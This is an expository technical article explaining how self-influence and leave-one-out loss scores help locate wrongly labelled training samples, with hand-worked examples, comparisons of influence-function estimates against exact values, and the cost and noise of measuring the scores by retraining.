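# Self-influence and leave-one-out loss as tests for wrong training labels

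## Wrong labels and the idea of leaving one sample out

Self-influence and leave-one-out loss are scores that help people find wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data. Both are based on how the model's errors would change if one sample were left out of training. This change tends to be unusual in size or direction when the sample's label is wrong, so someone who has time to check a few hundred labels out of many thousands can start with the samples whose scores stand out.

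### Loss, gradients and held-out data

In supervised learning, a training sample $z=(x,y)$ pairs an input $x$, such as a photograph, with a recorded label $y$, such as "cat". A model turns the input into a prediction by means of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the prediction matches the recorded label. Classifiers commonly use the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ samples as small as possible:

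$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta).$$

Only recorded labels enter this formula. A wrong label counts exactly as much as a right one, and training lowers the loss on both.

The gradient of a sample's loss is a list with one number for each parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that parameter increases. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, lowers the loss by taking many small steps in the direction opposite to the gradient. A step that lowers the loss on one sample can raise it on another, and at the minimum of the average loss the gradients of all the samples add up to zero. The fitted model is therefore a compromise among its training samples, and removing one of them changes the fitted parameters.

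A low training loss is poor evidence that the compromise is good. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and trained an image-recognition network on the result. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on its training data. Even if all its mistakes, 0.4% of the data, fell on altered samples, it had learned to reproduce at least 96% of the planted errors. On separate test photographs its accuracy was 87.0%, against 93.4% for a network trained on the original labels. The damage showed up only on data the network had not seen, which is why practitioners set aside held-out data, labelled samples kept out of training and used to measure the model's loss.

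### How labels go wrong

A noisy label is a wrong training label, and a mislabelled sample is a sample that has one. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) lists the usual sources: annotators' mistakes, ambiguous examples, and labels that come from rough rules or other software. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) cites estimates from 2017 and 2019 that between 8% and 20% of labels in real datasets are wrong.

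In the simplest model of label noise, errors are uniform, meaning that each label is wrong with a fixed probability $\delta$ and all the wrong classes are equally likely. With ten classes and $\delta=0.1$, a photograph of a dog has a 90% chance of being labelled "dog" and about a 1.1% chance of getting each of the nine other labels, such as "truck". Experimenters often plant errors of this kind because they are easy to generate. Many are also easy for a person to recognise, such as a dog labelled "truck".

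Real annotators tend to confuse particular classes. In class-dependent noise, the chance of each wrong label depends on the true class, so a dog is mislabelled "cat" far more often than "truck". *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives crowdsourced image labelling as a typical setting. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) points out that such noise is harder to deal with than uniform noise because the wrong labels look plausible. It can also do more damage. Myrtakis and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 20% rate of class-dependent errors cut test accuracy by up to about 20%.

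Both models give every sample of a class the same risk of error. This is seldom realistic, because a blurred or badly lit photograph invites more mistakes than a clear one. Researchers call errors that depend on the sample instance-dependent noise. Islam and colleagues produce it deliberately by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers label them. As the contrast of one dog photograph drops, the fur and snout disappear and the remaining silhouette looks like a black cat. In another image, speckle closes the open top of a handwritten 4 until it resembles a 9. Even a careful annotator may well mislabel such images, and a second annotator may not be able to settle which label is right.

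Sometimes no available label is right. For example, any label for a photograph of a fox will be wrong in a dataset that allows only "cat" and "dog". *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) lists this case, open-set noise, among the four common types. A checker can remove the sample or add a class.

### The leave-one-out effect and its two scores

Suppose that someone trains the same model twice, once on all the data and once on all the data except sample $z_i$. Call the resulting parameters $\hat\theta$ and $\hat\theta_{-i}$. The leave-one-out effect of $z_i$ on the loss at some sample $z$ is

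$$\Delta(z_i,z)=L(z,\hat\theta_{-i})-L(z,\hat\theta),$$

the loss after training without $z_i$ minus the loss after training with it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, use the same definition. If the loss at $z$ is 0.9 without $z_i$ and 0.4 with it, the effect is +0.5. A positive effect means that including the sample lowers the loss at $z$, and a negative effect means that including it raises the loss.

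The literature does not agree on the sign of influence. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) define influence as the change in loss when a sample receives slightly more weight in training. Their basic formulas give negative values for helpful samples, so the sign must be changed before comparing these values with leave-one-out effects.

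Chance also affects the measurement. Neural network training usually starts from random parameters and uses the samples in random order, so two runs on identical data can end with different losses. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that for such models, the effect of leaving out a sample should be averaged over repeated runs.

The choice of $z$ produces the two scores. Self-influence is the leave-one-out effect of a sample on its own loss:

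$$\text{self-influence}(z_i)=L(z_i,\hat\theta_{-i})-L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

Held-out influence is the leave-one-out effect on the average loss over $m$ held-out samples $v_1,\dots,v_m$:

$$\text{held-out influence}(z_i)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Delta(z_i,v_j).$$

Some papers sum over the held-out samples instead of averaging, which changes the scale of the score but not the ranking. Both names also apply to estimates of these quantities, because retraining a model for every sample usually takes too much computation. Self-influence requires only the training set, while held-out influence also requires a second set of labels, which Myrtakis and colleagues assume, as is common, are correct.

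### Why a wrong label stands out

A small example with ten nearly identical photographs of cats shows how the two scores behave. Nine are labelled "cat", coded as 0, and one is labelled "dog", coded as 1. The model predicts a single number for all ten, and the loss is the squared difference between that number and the recorded label. The prediction that minimises the average loss is the mean of the labels, 0.1. Removing the wrongly labelled photograph changes the mean to 0, and removing a correctly labelled one changes it to 1/9. The held-out data are more photographs of the same kind, all labelled "cat".

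| Training sample | Its own loss without it | Its own loss with it | Self-influence | Held-out influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong "dog" | 1.00 | 0.81 | +0.19 | −0.010 |
| Any correct "cat" | 0.0123 | 0.0100 | +0.0023 | +0.0023 |

The wrong sample has 81 times the self-influence of a correct one. Without it, the other nine samples give a prediction of 0, as far as possible from its recorded label. Including it moves the prediction slightly towards that label. Removing a correct sample changes little, because eight others with the same label remain. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) gives the same explanation for real image data: a clean sample is likely to have similar samples with similar labels, whereas a randomly mislabelled one has hardly any.

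Including a mislabelled sample in training lowers its own loss, here from 1.00 to 0.81, and its self-influence is positive. Pruthi and colleagues use the word "proponent" for a sample that reduces a given loss, and they describe mislabelled samples as strong proponents for themselves. A wrong label hurts the sample's own fit only in the sense that the model fits the sample badly when it is left out of training. Including the sample does harm the fit of other samples. Every correctly labelled cat, in training or held out, has a loss of 0.01 when the sample wrongly labelled "dog" is included and a loss of 0 when it is left out.

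The model in the example has only one number to adjust, so it cannot fit the wrong label well even when it trains on it, but a large neural network can. The network may give the recorded label a probability of 0.01 after training without the sample and 0.99 after training with it. The logarithmic loss then falls from about 4.6 to about 0.01, so self-influence, the difference between the two, is nearly as large as the leave-one-out loss. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) calls it memorisation when a model predicts the recorded label after training on the sample but would be unlikely to do so otherwise. Because such a network can have a very low training loss on a mislabelled sample, its training loss reveals little, but its leave-one-out loss still reveals the error.

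All of this depends on most of the other labels being right. If six of the ten photographs were labelled "dog", the prediction would be 0.6, and each of the four correct samples would have a self-influence of about 0.084, against 0.038 for each wrong one. A person who checked the highest scores first would therefore see the correct labels first. If the held-out labels were right, held-out influence would still separate the two groups, at about −0.051 for a wrong sample and +0.084 for a correct one. Uniform errors seldom form local majorities like this unless they are very frequent. Such majorities form more easily when two classes are systematically confused, or when one annotator misreads a batch of hard images in the same way.

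The rest of the training data may also fail to support a correct label. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* is mainly about rare and atypical samples, which have few similar samples in the training data and whose labels a model may have to memorise to predict well. High self-influence is therefore evidence that the rest of the data do not predict the recorded label, and a wrong label is one possible reason for this.

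### From regression diagnostics to machine learning

Statisticians studied how a single observation affects a fitted model long before neural networks were in common use. In linear regression by least squares, one bad point can ruin the fit. Hammoudeh and Lowd reproduce a textbook picture in which the data follow the line $y=2x$ except for one point at $x=5$, $y=1.2$, and the line fitted to all the points predicts every one of them poorly. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated the problem with calculus. The influence curve is essentially the derivative of an estimate with respect to the data, and describes how far a small contamination can move the estimate.

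Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far the fitted coefficients moved when each observation was deleted in turn. For linear regression, this takes one fit instead of $n+1$, because the effect of each deletion can be calculated from the fit to the full data. One of Cook's examples related employment from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. The year with the largest error relative to its expected spread was 1956, but deleting 1951 moved the coefficients most. Cook remarked that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean conflict, which suggests an unusual year rather than a wrong figure. Cook and Weisberg developed these diagnostics further, notably in their 1982 book *Residuals and Influence in Regression*.

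The datasets in this early work were tiny, sometimes a few dozen cases. In 2017, Koh and Liang brought the approach into modern machine learning with influence functions, which use gradients and curvature to estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. They applied these to models with thousands of parameters. One use they proposed was correcting training labels. Since nobody can review every label in a large dataset, they suggested that experts start with the samples that have the highest self-influence. They tested this on emails after flipping some of the spam labels.

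## Choosing which loss to measure: the sample's own or the held-out loss

Self-influence and held-out influence compare the same two trained models and differ only in the sample on which they measure the loss. The choice of sample determines whether the sign of a score is informative, how wrong the usual estimates can be, and what data a user needs besides the training set. We can show most of this by hand with a dataset of five labels.

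### Five labels worked by hand

A factory tests five bearings of the same type and records 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. The labels are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the 1 is a clerk's mistake. The model's inputs don't distinguish one bearing from another, so it predicts a single constant $\theta$ for all of them. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(y-\theta)^2$. The held-out data are one more bearing, which passed and is labeled 0.

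The best constant is the mean of the training labels. With all five samples it is 0.2, without the odd sample it is 0, and without one of the zeros it is 1/4, or 0.25. These three predictions give every leave-one-out effect. For the odd sample,

$$\text{self-influence}=\tfrac12(1-0)^2-\tfrac12(1-0.2)^2=0.5-0.32=0.18,$$

$$\text{held-out influence}=\tfrac12(0-0)^2-\tfrac12(0-0.2)^2=0-0.02=-0.02.$$

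For each of the zeros, both scores are $\tfrac12(0.25)^2-\tfrac12(0.2)^2=0.03125-0.02=0.01125$. They coincide because the held-out bearing has the same label and receives the same prediction.

To estimate these effects with an influence function, Koh and Liang treat the removal of a sample as a small reduction in its weight, by $1/n$, and extrapolate from the slope and curvature of the loss at the fitted parameters. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the training sample's loss, $g$ the gradient of the loss at the sample of interest, and $H$ the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. With positive values for helpful samples, the estimated leave-one-out effect is

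$$\frac1n\,g^\top H^{-1}g_i.$$

The bearing model has one parameter, so all these quantities are single numbers. The derivative of the loss is $\theta-y$, which is $-0.8$ for the odd sample and 0.2 for each zero and for the held-out bearing. The second derivative is 1. The estimated self-influence is $(-0.8)^2/5=0.128$ for the odd sample and $0.2^2/5=0.008$ for each zero. The estimated held-out influence is $0.2\times(-0.8)/5=-0.032$ for the odd sample and $0.2\times0.2/5=0.008$ for each zero.

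| Training sample | Exact self-influence | Estimate | Exact held-out influence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odd 1 | 0.18 | 0.128 | −0.02 | −0.032 |
| Each 0 | 0.01125 | 0.008 | +0.01125 | +0.008 |

The estimate is 29% too small for self-influence but overstates the harm to the held-out loss by 60%. Two approximations cause these errors. First, the formula estimates that removing the odd sample moves the prediction by 0.16, from 0.2 to 0.04, when the true move is 0.2. Second, it treats the loss as a straight line, but the true loss curves upwards, which adds half the square of the move, here 0.02, to the change in loss. Both approximations make the odd sample's self-influence look smaller. For the held-out loss, a straight line with the full move would give $-0.04$. The shortened move brings the estimate closer to zero, but by less than the omitted 0.02, so the estimate still overstates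 the harm.

The ranking survives in this case. The odd sample's self-influence is 16 times that of a zero, whether exact or estimated.

### Why exact self-influence is never negative

All the self-influences in the table are positive, and no choice of labels could have made one negative. Let $R_{-i}(\theta)$ be the total loss on every training sample except $z_i$. The parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise $R_{-i}(\theta)+L(z_i,\theta)$, and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ minimise $R_{-i}(\theta)$ alone. Each set of parameters is at least as good as the other on its own objective:

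$$R_{-i}(\hat\theta)+L(z_i,\hat\theta)\;\le\;R_{-i}(\hat\theta_{-i})+L(z_i,\hat\theta_{-i}),$$

$$R_{-i}(\hat\theta_{-i})\;\le\;R_{-i}(\hat\theta).$$

Adding the two lines cancels the $R_{-i}$ terms and leaves $L(z_i,\hat\theta)\le L(z_i,\hat\theta_{-i})$, so self-influence is zero or more. The proof requires only that both sets of parameters be global minima, so the loss need not be smooth or convex. The proof still holds with a penalty on large parameters, as long as the same penalty appears in both objectives.

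Learning theorists rely on the same ordering. Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, assume that the leave-one-out error seldom falls below the training error, and point out that algorithms that minimise training error meet this condition. Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2004), in *On Stability and Concentration of Measure*, note that for such algorithms a certain stability condition is the same whether it uses the leave-one-out change or its absolute value, as one would expect of a quantity that cannot be negative.

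Neural network training is not guaranteed to reach a global minimum, so retraining a network without a sample may give a negative self-influence. This value reflects where the two training runs happened to end and is not evidence that the label is right.

Correct and wrong labels both have positive self-influence, so only its size can signal an error, and that size can be judged only against other samples in the same model. When the model is unstable, self-influence is high throughout the training set, whatever the quality of the labels. Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability*, prove a related result for models that minimise training loss. For these models, self-influence averaged over possible training sets is at least the expected loss of the model trained without one sample minus the lowest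 expected loss any model of its class could reach.

A held-out sample belongs to neither objective in the proof, so held-out influence can be positive or negative. Kim, Kim and Yang (2023) explain in *GEX* that the sign shows whether a training sample benefits others, and the size shows how strong its effect is.

### Leverage and the failure at a near-perfect fit

Linear regression replaces the constant with a prediction $\hat y_i=x_i^\top\hat\theta$ that depends on the inputs. The residual $e_i=y_i-\hat y_i$ is the error that remains after training on the sample. The leverage $h_i$ measures how strongly the sample's own label pulls its prediction: if $y_i$ rises by 1, $\hat y_i$ rises by $h_i$. With the inputs of all the samples as the rows of a matrix $X$,

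$$h_i=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i.$$

Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the inputs. The leverages of all samples add up to the number of coefficients if the data determine every coefficient. The bearing model has one coefficient and five samples with equal leverage, so each sample's leverage is 1/5.

A short argument gives the residual that the model would have without the sample. Let $t_i$ be the prediction at $x_i$ after training on the other samples only. If the sample's label happened to be $t_i$, adding it would leave the fit unchanged, because the model would already predict it perfectly. Changing that label from $t_i$ to the recorded $y_i$ moves the prediction by $h_i(y_i-t_i)$. Therefore $\hat y_i=t_i+h_i(y_i-t_i)$, and subtracting both sides from $y_i$ gives

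$$e_i=(1-h_i)(y_i-t_i),\qquad\text{so}\qquad y_i-t_i=\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The exact self-influence under half squared error is the loss at this left-out residual minus the loss at $e_i$:

$$\text{self-influence}(z_i)=\tfrac12 e_i^2\left[\frac{1}{(1-h_i)^2}-1\right].$$

For the influence function, the gradient is $-e_ix_i$ and the Hessian of the total loss is $X^\top X$, so the estimate is $h_ie_i^2$. For the odd bearing, with $e=0.8$ and $h=0.2$, the two formulas give 0.18 and 0.128, as before.

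The estimate equals $2h_i$ times the sample's training loss. If all samples have the same leverage, ranking them by estimated self-influence is the same as ranking them by training loss. The estimate adds only differences in leverage, and it accounts for them poorly when leverage is high. The next table fixes the left-out residual at 1, so every sample has the same held-out loss.

| Leverage | Residual after training on the sample | Estimated self-influence | Exact self-influence |
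|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.00995 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.128 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.495 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |

As the leverage approaches 1, the model fits the label almost exactly. The residual therefore approaches zero, and so does the estimate, which contains the residual's square, while the true effect approaches one half. The estimate peaks at a leverage of 1/3 and then falls, so a sample with a leverage of 0.9 scores slightly below one with a leverage of 0.01, although its true self-influence is about 50 times as large. A person checking labels in order of the estimate would reach some of the most strongly memorised errors last.

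Held-out estimates also shrink relative to the true effect as leverage grows, but more slowly. Let $e_v$ be the residual at a held-out sample and $h_{vi}=x_v^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$ the weight of training label $i$ in the prediction there. Removing training sample $i$ adds $s=h_{vi}e_i/(1-h_i)$ to the held-out residual. This changes the held-out loss by exactly $e_vs+\tfrac12s^2$. The estimate is $e_ve_ih_{vi}$, which is $(1-h_i)$ times the first term. At a leverage of 0.99, the estimate is one hundredth of that term, while estimated self-influence is about one five-thousandth of its true value. Self-influence shrinks faster because its estimate contains the training residual twice, and the held-out estimate contains it only once.

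Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, multiply the predicted parameter change by $1/(1-h_i)$, which makes the predicted parameters exact in linear regression. The user must then compute the loss at those parameters. Multiplying the corrected change by the gradient at the original parameters still gives 0.0099 in the last row of the table, where the true value is 0.5.

Rubinstein and Hopkins ran their experiments with logistic regression, a linear classifier, on images, emails and sounds. They removed groups of between 0.1% and 5% of the training samples, refitted the model, and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. The ordinary influence function typically understated the changes, while the rescaled version stayed close to them. On film reviews with 512 features each, the two methods agreed when there were far more samples than features, but the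 ordinary one became less accurate as the number of reviews fell. On 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish with 2,048 features each, the ordinary influence function was accurate only with a strong penalty on large parameters, which lowers every sample's leverage.

One of their tests comes close to a direct check of self-influence for a wrong label. They put a mislabelled test image into the training set, for example an automobile labelled "truck", and predicted how removing it would change the model's output for that same image. The ordinary estimate again tended to be too small.

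A model with enough freedom can fit every training label exactly, which makes $e_i=0$ and $h_i=1$. The formula for the left-out residual then reads 0/0, but the residual itself still exists. Rangamani and colleagues study kernel regression, which predicts from a matrix $K$ of similarities between training samples and fits all labels exactly when $K$ has an inverse. For the exact fit that a vanishing penalty on large parameters selects, the left-out residual is

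$$y_i-t_i=\frac{[K^{-1}y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

The training loss is zero in this case, so self-influence equals the leave-one-out loss.

Kim and colleagues prove that if a neural network has zero training loss under squared error, its Hessian $H$ also has no inverse whenever $P$ exceeds $NK$, where $P$ is the number of parameters, $N$ the number of training samples and $K$ the number of outputs. At least $P-NK$ directions then have no curvature. Damping, the usual remedy, adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$, but if every sample's gradient is zero, every influence estimate is still zero.

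Even exact self-influence depends on both a sample's leverage and how badly the model predicts its label when the sample is left out. Suppose a correctly labelled sample has unusual inputs, a leverage of 0.9 and a left-out residual of 0.3, while a wrongly labelled sample has ordinary inputs, a leverage of 0.04 and a left-out residual of 1. Their self-influences are 0.045 and 0.039, so the correctly labelled sample ranks as more suspect. Their leave-one-out losses are 0.045 and 0.5. Leave-one-out loss is the better signal here because self-influence subtracts the training loss, which removes most of the evidence against a wrong label that the model did not fit.

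### The same formulas for logistic regression

A logistic regression model outputs the probability of one of two classes. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the fitted model gives to the recorded label of sample $i$. The gradient of the logarithmic loss has the size of $x_i$ times $1-q_i$, and the Hessian of the total loss is $\sum_j q_j(1-q_j)x_jx_j^\top$, plus a term for any penalty. The leverage, in the form that Rubinstein and Hopkins use, is $h_i=q_i(1-q_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$, with $H$ now the Hessian of the total. The estimated self-influence becomes

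$$(1-q_i)^2\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i=h_i\,\frac{1-q_i}{q_i},$$

which is the leverage times the odds against the recorded label. With a leverage of 0.05, a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 scores 0.45, and one to which it gives 0.9 scores about 0.006.

Koh and Liang explain the two factors on the left separately. The factor $1-q_i$ gives more influence to samples that the model fits badly. The inverse Hessian measures the resistance of the other training samples, so a sample has more influence if it pulls the parameters in a direction in which the other samples vary little.

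Leverage cannot exceed 1 in this model either, so the estimate is at most $(1-q_i)/q_i$. When the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.99, the estimated self-influence is at most 0.0101. If the probability would have been 0.01 after training without the sample, the true self-influence is about 4.6, at least 450 times the estimate.

Statisticians have long had a better approximation. Pregibon showed in 1981 how to apply the linear-regression deletion formula as a single corrective step, as Rodríguez explains in his lecture notes. The step includes the factor $1/(1-h_i)$ and keeps the curvature weights $q_j(1-q_j)$ from the full fit, although deleting the point would change them. According to Breheny's slides for a course on advanced regression, the results are usually good but can be quite different from the truth for a point with very large influence. *Influence Measures for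 GLM Logit*, a documentation page for the Python statistics library statsmodels, says that one-step approximations understate large changes but still make influential observations easy to see. That is often enough for deciding which labels to check first.

### What each score requires

Self-influence needs only the training data. For this reason, Koh and Liang chose it for their spam experiment, in which they assumed no access to test data, and Zhu and Cangelosi recommend it as an unsupervised way to decide which labels to check first.

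Self-influence doesn't measure how a sample affects the loss on other samples, so a sample can have a high score without affecting the predictions that users care about. Gradient-based estimates capture even less. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* points out that they amount to the size of the sample's own gradient, which is small for any label the model has already fitted.

Held-out influence estimates how a training label affects the model's performance on new data, and its sign indicates whether the label helps or harms. It can also take less computation to estimate. One calculation with the inverse Hessian for the average held-out gradient serves every training sample, whereas self-influence needs a separate calculation for each, as Kim and colleagues note of one common method. The drawback is that held-out influence requires held-out labels that are correct and cover the cases that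 matter. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) states the working assumption that correctly labelled samples reduce the loss on a clean validation set and mislabelled ones have adverse effects.

Single held-out samples often violate that assumption. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed the influence of the training images on one test image of a 7. Many of the harmful training images were themselves 7s. These 7s differed so much from the test image in the features the model used that training on them made the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7. Averaging over many held-out samples reduces this problem, because an unusual 7 that raises the loss on one test image may lower it on others.

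Averaging does not help when a whole group is badly represented. In another experiment, Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Three of the 24 children under ten in the training data had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the others, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these test children, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had returned were strongly harmful and the fourth was strongly helpful. No label had been changed, and the mistakes could be traced through held-out influence to the selection of patients.

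The held-out data may also share a fault with the training data. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of pictures in which seagulls nearly always appear against the sea. If the held-out pictures follow the same pattern, the held-out loss will show little benefit from a training picture of a seagull in a desert, even though that picture could teach the model to recognise the bird itself. Jung and colleagues consider it impractical to identify such a bias in advance and assemble an unbiased set, so they prefer self-influence. In their tests, however, ordinary self-influence was also poor at finding the samples that went against the bias.

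### When the odd label is correct

Now suppose the clerk made no mistake and the fifth bearing did fail, in a way that is rare. The five labels are the same as before, so the fitted constants don't change and the odd sample's self-influence is still 0.18. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, a sample that is the only one of its kind has no other samples to help lower its loss.

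Held-out influence does not change either, as long as the only held-out bearing is one that passed. It changes if the held-out data contain failures. On a held-out failure, the odd sample's effect is $+0.18$, by the same calculation as its self-influence. If a share $\pi$ of the held-out bearings failed, its average effect is

$$-0.02(1-\pi)+0.18\pi=-0.02+0.2\pi.$$

The model predicts a failure rate of 20% with the sample and 0% without it. The sample is therefore helpful when more than 10% of held-out bearings failed, because 20% is then the closer prediction, and harmful when fewer than 10% did. If one bearing in a held-out set of ten failed, the sample's score is zero.

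Wrong held-out labels affect the calculation in the same way. If the clerk also recorded one of ten passing held-out bearings as a failure, the wrong training label would have a held-out influence of zero and no longer look harmful.

The influence function also adds error. The average held-out gradient is $0.2-\pi$, so the estimate for the odd sample is $(0.2-\pi)(-0.8)/5$. This estimate changes sign at a failure rate of 20%, while the exact influence changes sign at 10%. At 15%, the exact held-out influence is $+0.01$ and the estimate is $-0.008$, so a user who relied on the estimate would classify a correct and useful record as harmful.

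A correct record can raise the held-out loss even when the calculation is exact and the held-out labels are perfect. If 5% of bearings fail and the odd sample among the five is a real failure, including it raises the predicted failure rate from 0 to 20%. That is further from the true rate, so the sample's held-out influence is $-0.01$. The negative sign correctly indicates that the sample increases the model's loss, but someone has to check the test log to find out whether the bearing failed.

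## Measuring the scores by retraining

The most direct way to get either score is to follow its definition by training the model once on all $n$ samples, then $n$ more times with a different sample left out each time, and comparing the losses. This takes $n+1$ training runs and needs no gradients, Hessian or damping.

For a neural network, those runs can take years. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) report training times for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. One run takes about four hours on one graphics processor (GPU), with 160 passes through the data at about 90 seconds each. At that speed, 50,001 runs would take about 23 years. Their network for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, trains in three and a half minutes, but 60,001 runs would still take nearly five months.

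### Why one run per sample is not enough

Even if someone did all $n+1$ runs, the scores would be unreliable, because runs on the same data differ by chance. These differences depend on the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) compared 500 seeds on CIFAR-10 and found that the seed alone could easily explain a difference of 0.5 percentage points in accuracy. That is 50 images in a test set of 10,000, far more than one training photograph out of 50,000 is likely to affect.

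*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) also finds that seeds which do well on one test set do no better than average on another, so runs differ less in overall quality than in which images they get wrong. Those differences still matter here, because a leave-one-out effect is a change in the loss on particular images.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of one training image on one test image can be distinguished from this noise. They used two datasets small enough to leave out every training image in turn, one of 150 handwritten digits of three kinds and one of 500 photographs from CIFAR-10. They trained a small network with and without each image, from ten random starts, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. They computed a p-value for every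 pair of training and test images, which is the probability of an average difference at least that large if the training image had no effect. The p-values averaged 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05.

Much of the noise came from the starting parameters. When all runs shared the same start and only the grouping of samples into batches varied, the average p-value fell to 0.025 for the digits, though only to 0.49 for the photographs. With a larger model, a vision transformer, the average for the digits rose back to 0.79. Even these p-values are probably too low, because the test wrongly treats all 2,500 pairings of 50 checkpoints with 50 others as independent observations.

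Noise of this size can make a ranking useless. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) measured how leaving out each of 20 CIFAR-10 photographs changed held-out accuracy, and repeated the measurement with five seeds. The rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of about 0.001, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Wang and Jia also changed 10% of the labels in 13 datasets and flagged the 10% of samples with the lowest leave-one-out scores. On CIFAR-10, about 9% of the flagged samples had wrong labels, no better than picking at random. The highest share on any dataset was 17%.

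Both experiments measured effects on other data. A wrong label usually has a much larger effect on the sample's own prediction, so noise affects self-influence less. But a single pair of runs can still mislead. Suppose a network always predicts an ambiguous photograph's label after training on it, and predicts that label in half of all runs without it. A single run without the photograph is equally likely to make the label look fully memorised or not memorised at all. It takes an average over many runs to show that the true score is halfway between the two.

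### The memorisation score and its price

Feldman and Zhang work with such averages. Their memorisation score is self-influence measured in accuracy instead of loss:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{model trained with }z_i\text{ predicts }y_i]-\Pr[\text{model trained without }z_i\text{ predicts }y_i].$$

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. A mislabelled photograph scores 1 if the network always predicts its wrong label when trained on it and never does when trained without it. A typical photograph that the network gets right in both cases scores 0.

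Each run gives a yes or no for each sample, and the average of $k$ such results has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, so getting the error down to $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs. Each sample needs its own set of runs that leave it out, so Feldman and Zhang put the total for $n$ samples at about $n/\sigma^2$. For 50,000 samples and $\sigma=0.1$, this is 5 million runs. At four hours per run, they would take roughly 2,300 years on one processor.

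They also mention that Carlini and colleagues had earlier tried, by leaving images out directly, to find single MNIST training images that influence single test images, but failed. Feldman and Zhang later found 35 such pairs in MNIST with a different procedure.

### Training on random subsets

The direct procedure is wasteful because each model provides information about only one missing sample. If every model instead leaves out a large random part of the data, it provides information about all the samples it did not see. Feldman and Zhang's estimator works as follows:

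1. Choose a subset size $m$ and draw $t$ random subsets of that size from the training data.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. Record, for every model and every sample in the full dataset, whether the model predicts the sample's recorded label.
4. For each sample, divide the models into those that trained on it and those that did not.
5. Subtract the share of correct predictions among the models that did not see the sample from the share among those that did.

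Here "correct" means only that the prediction matches the recorded label. Suppose 4,000 models are each trained on 70% of the data. For any given sample, about 2,800 models were trained on it and 1,200 were not. If 2,772 of the first group and 36 of the second predict the recorded label, the score is $0.99-0.03=0.96$. The same models can be used to measure held-out influence. In step 3, the user records their predictions on held-out samples instead, and the subtraction shows how each training sample affects the predictions on each held-out sample.

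Feldman and Zhang prove a bound on the error. With $p$ the smaller of $m/n$ and $1-m/n$, the expected squared error for any sample is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt}+\frac{1}{(1-p)t}+\frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}.$$

The bound depends on the number of samples $n$ only through the fraction $m/n$, so about $1/\sigma^2$ runs are enough for all samples at once. With 70% subsets, 480 runs bring the error bound down to 0.1, while the direct procedure needs millions of runs to reach the same error. The bound is also loose. With just 100 models, about 30 were trained without a given sample, and the formula for the difference between two proportions already gives a standard error of at most 0.11.

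Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with each model trained on a 70% subset. The errors are therefore at most about 0.035 for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 0.05 for ImageNet, according to the bound. Their training times imply about 16,000 processor-hours for the CIFAR-100 models and about 800,000 for the ImageNet models, so the method still requires a lot of computation.

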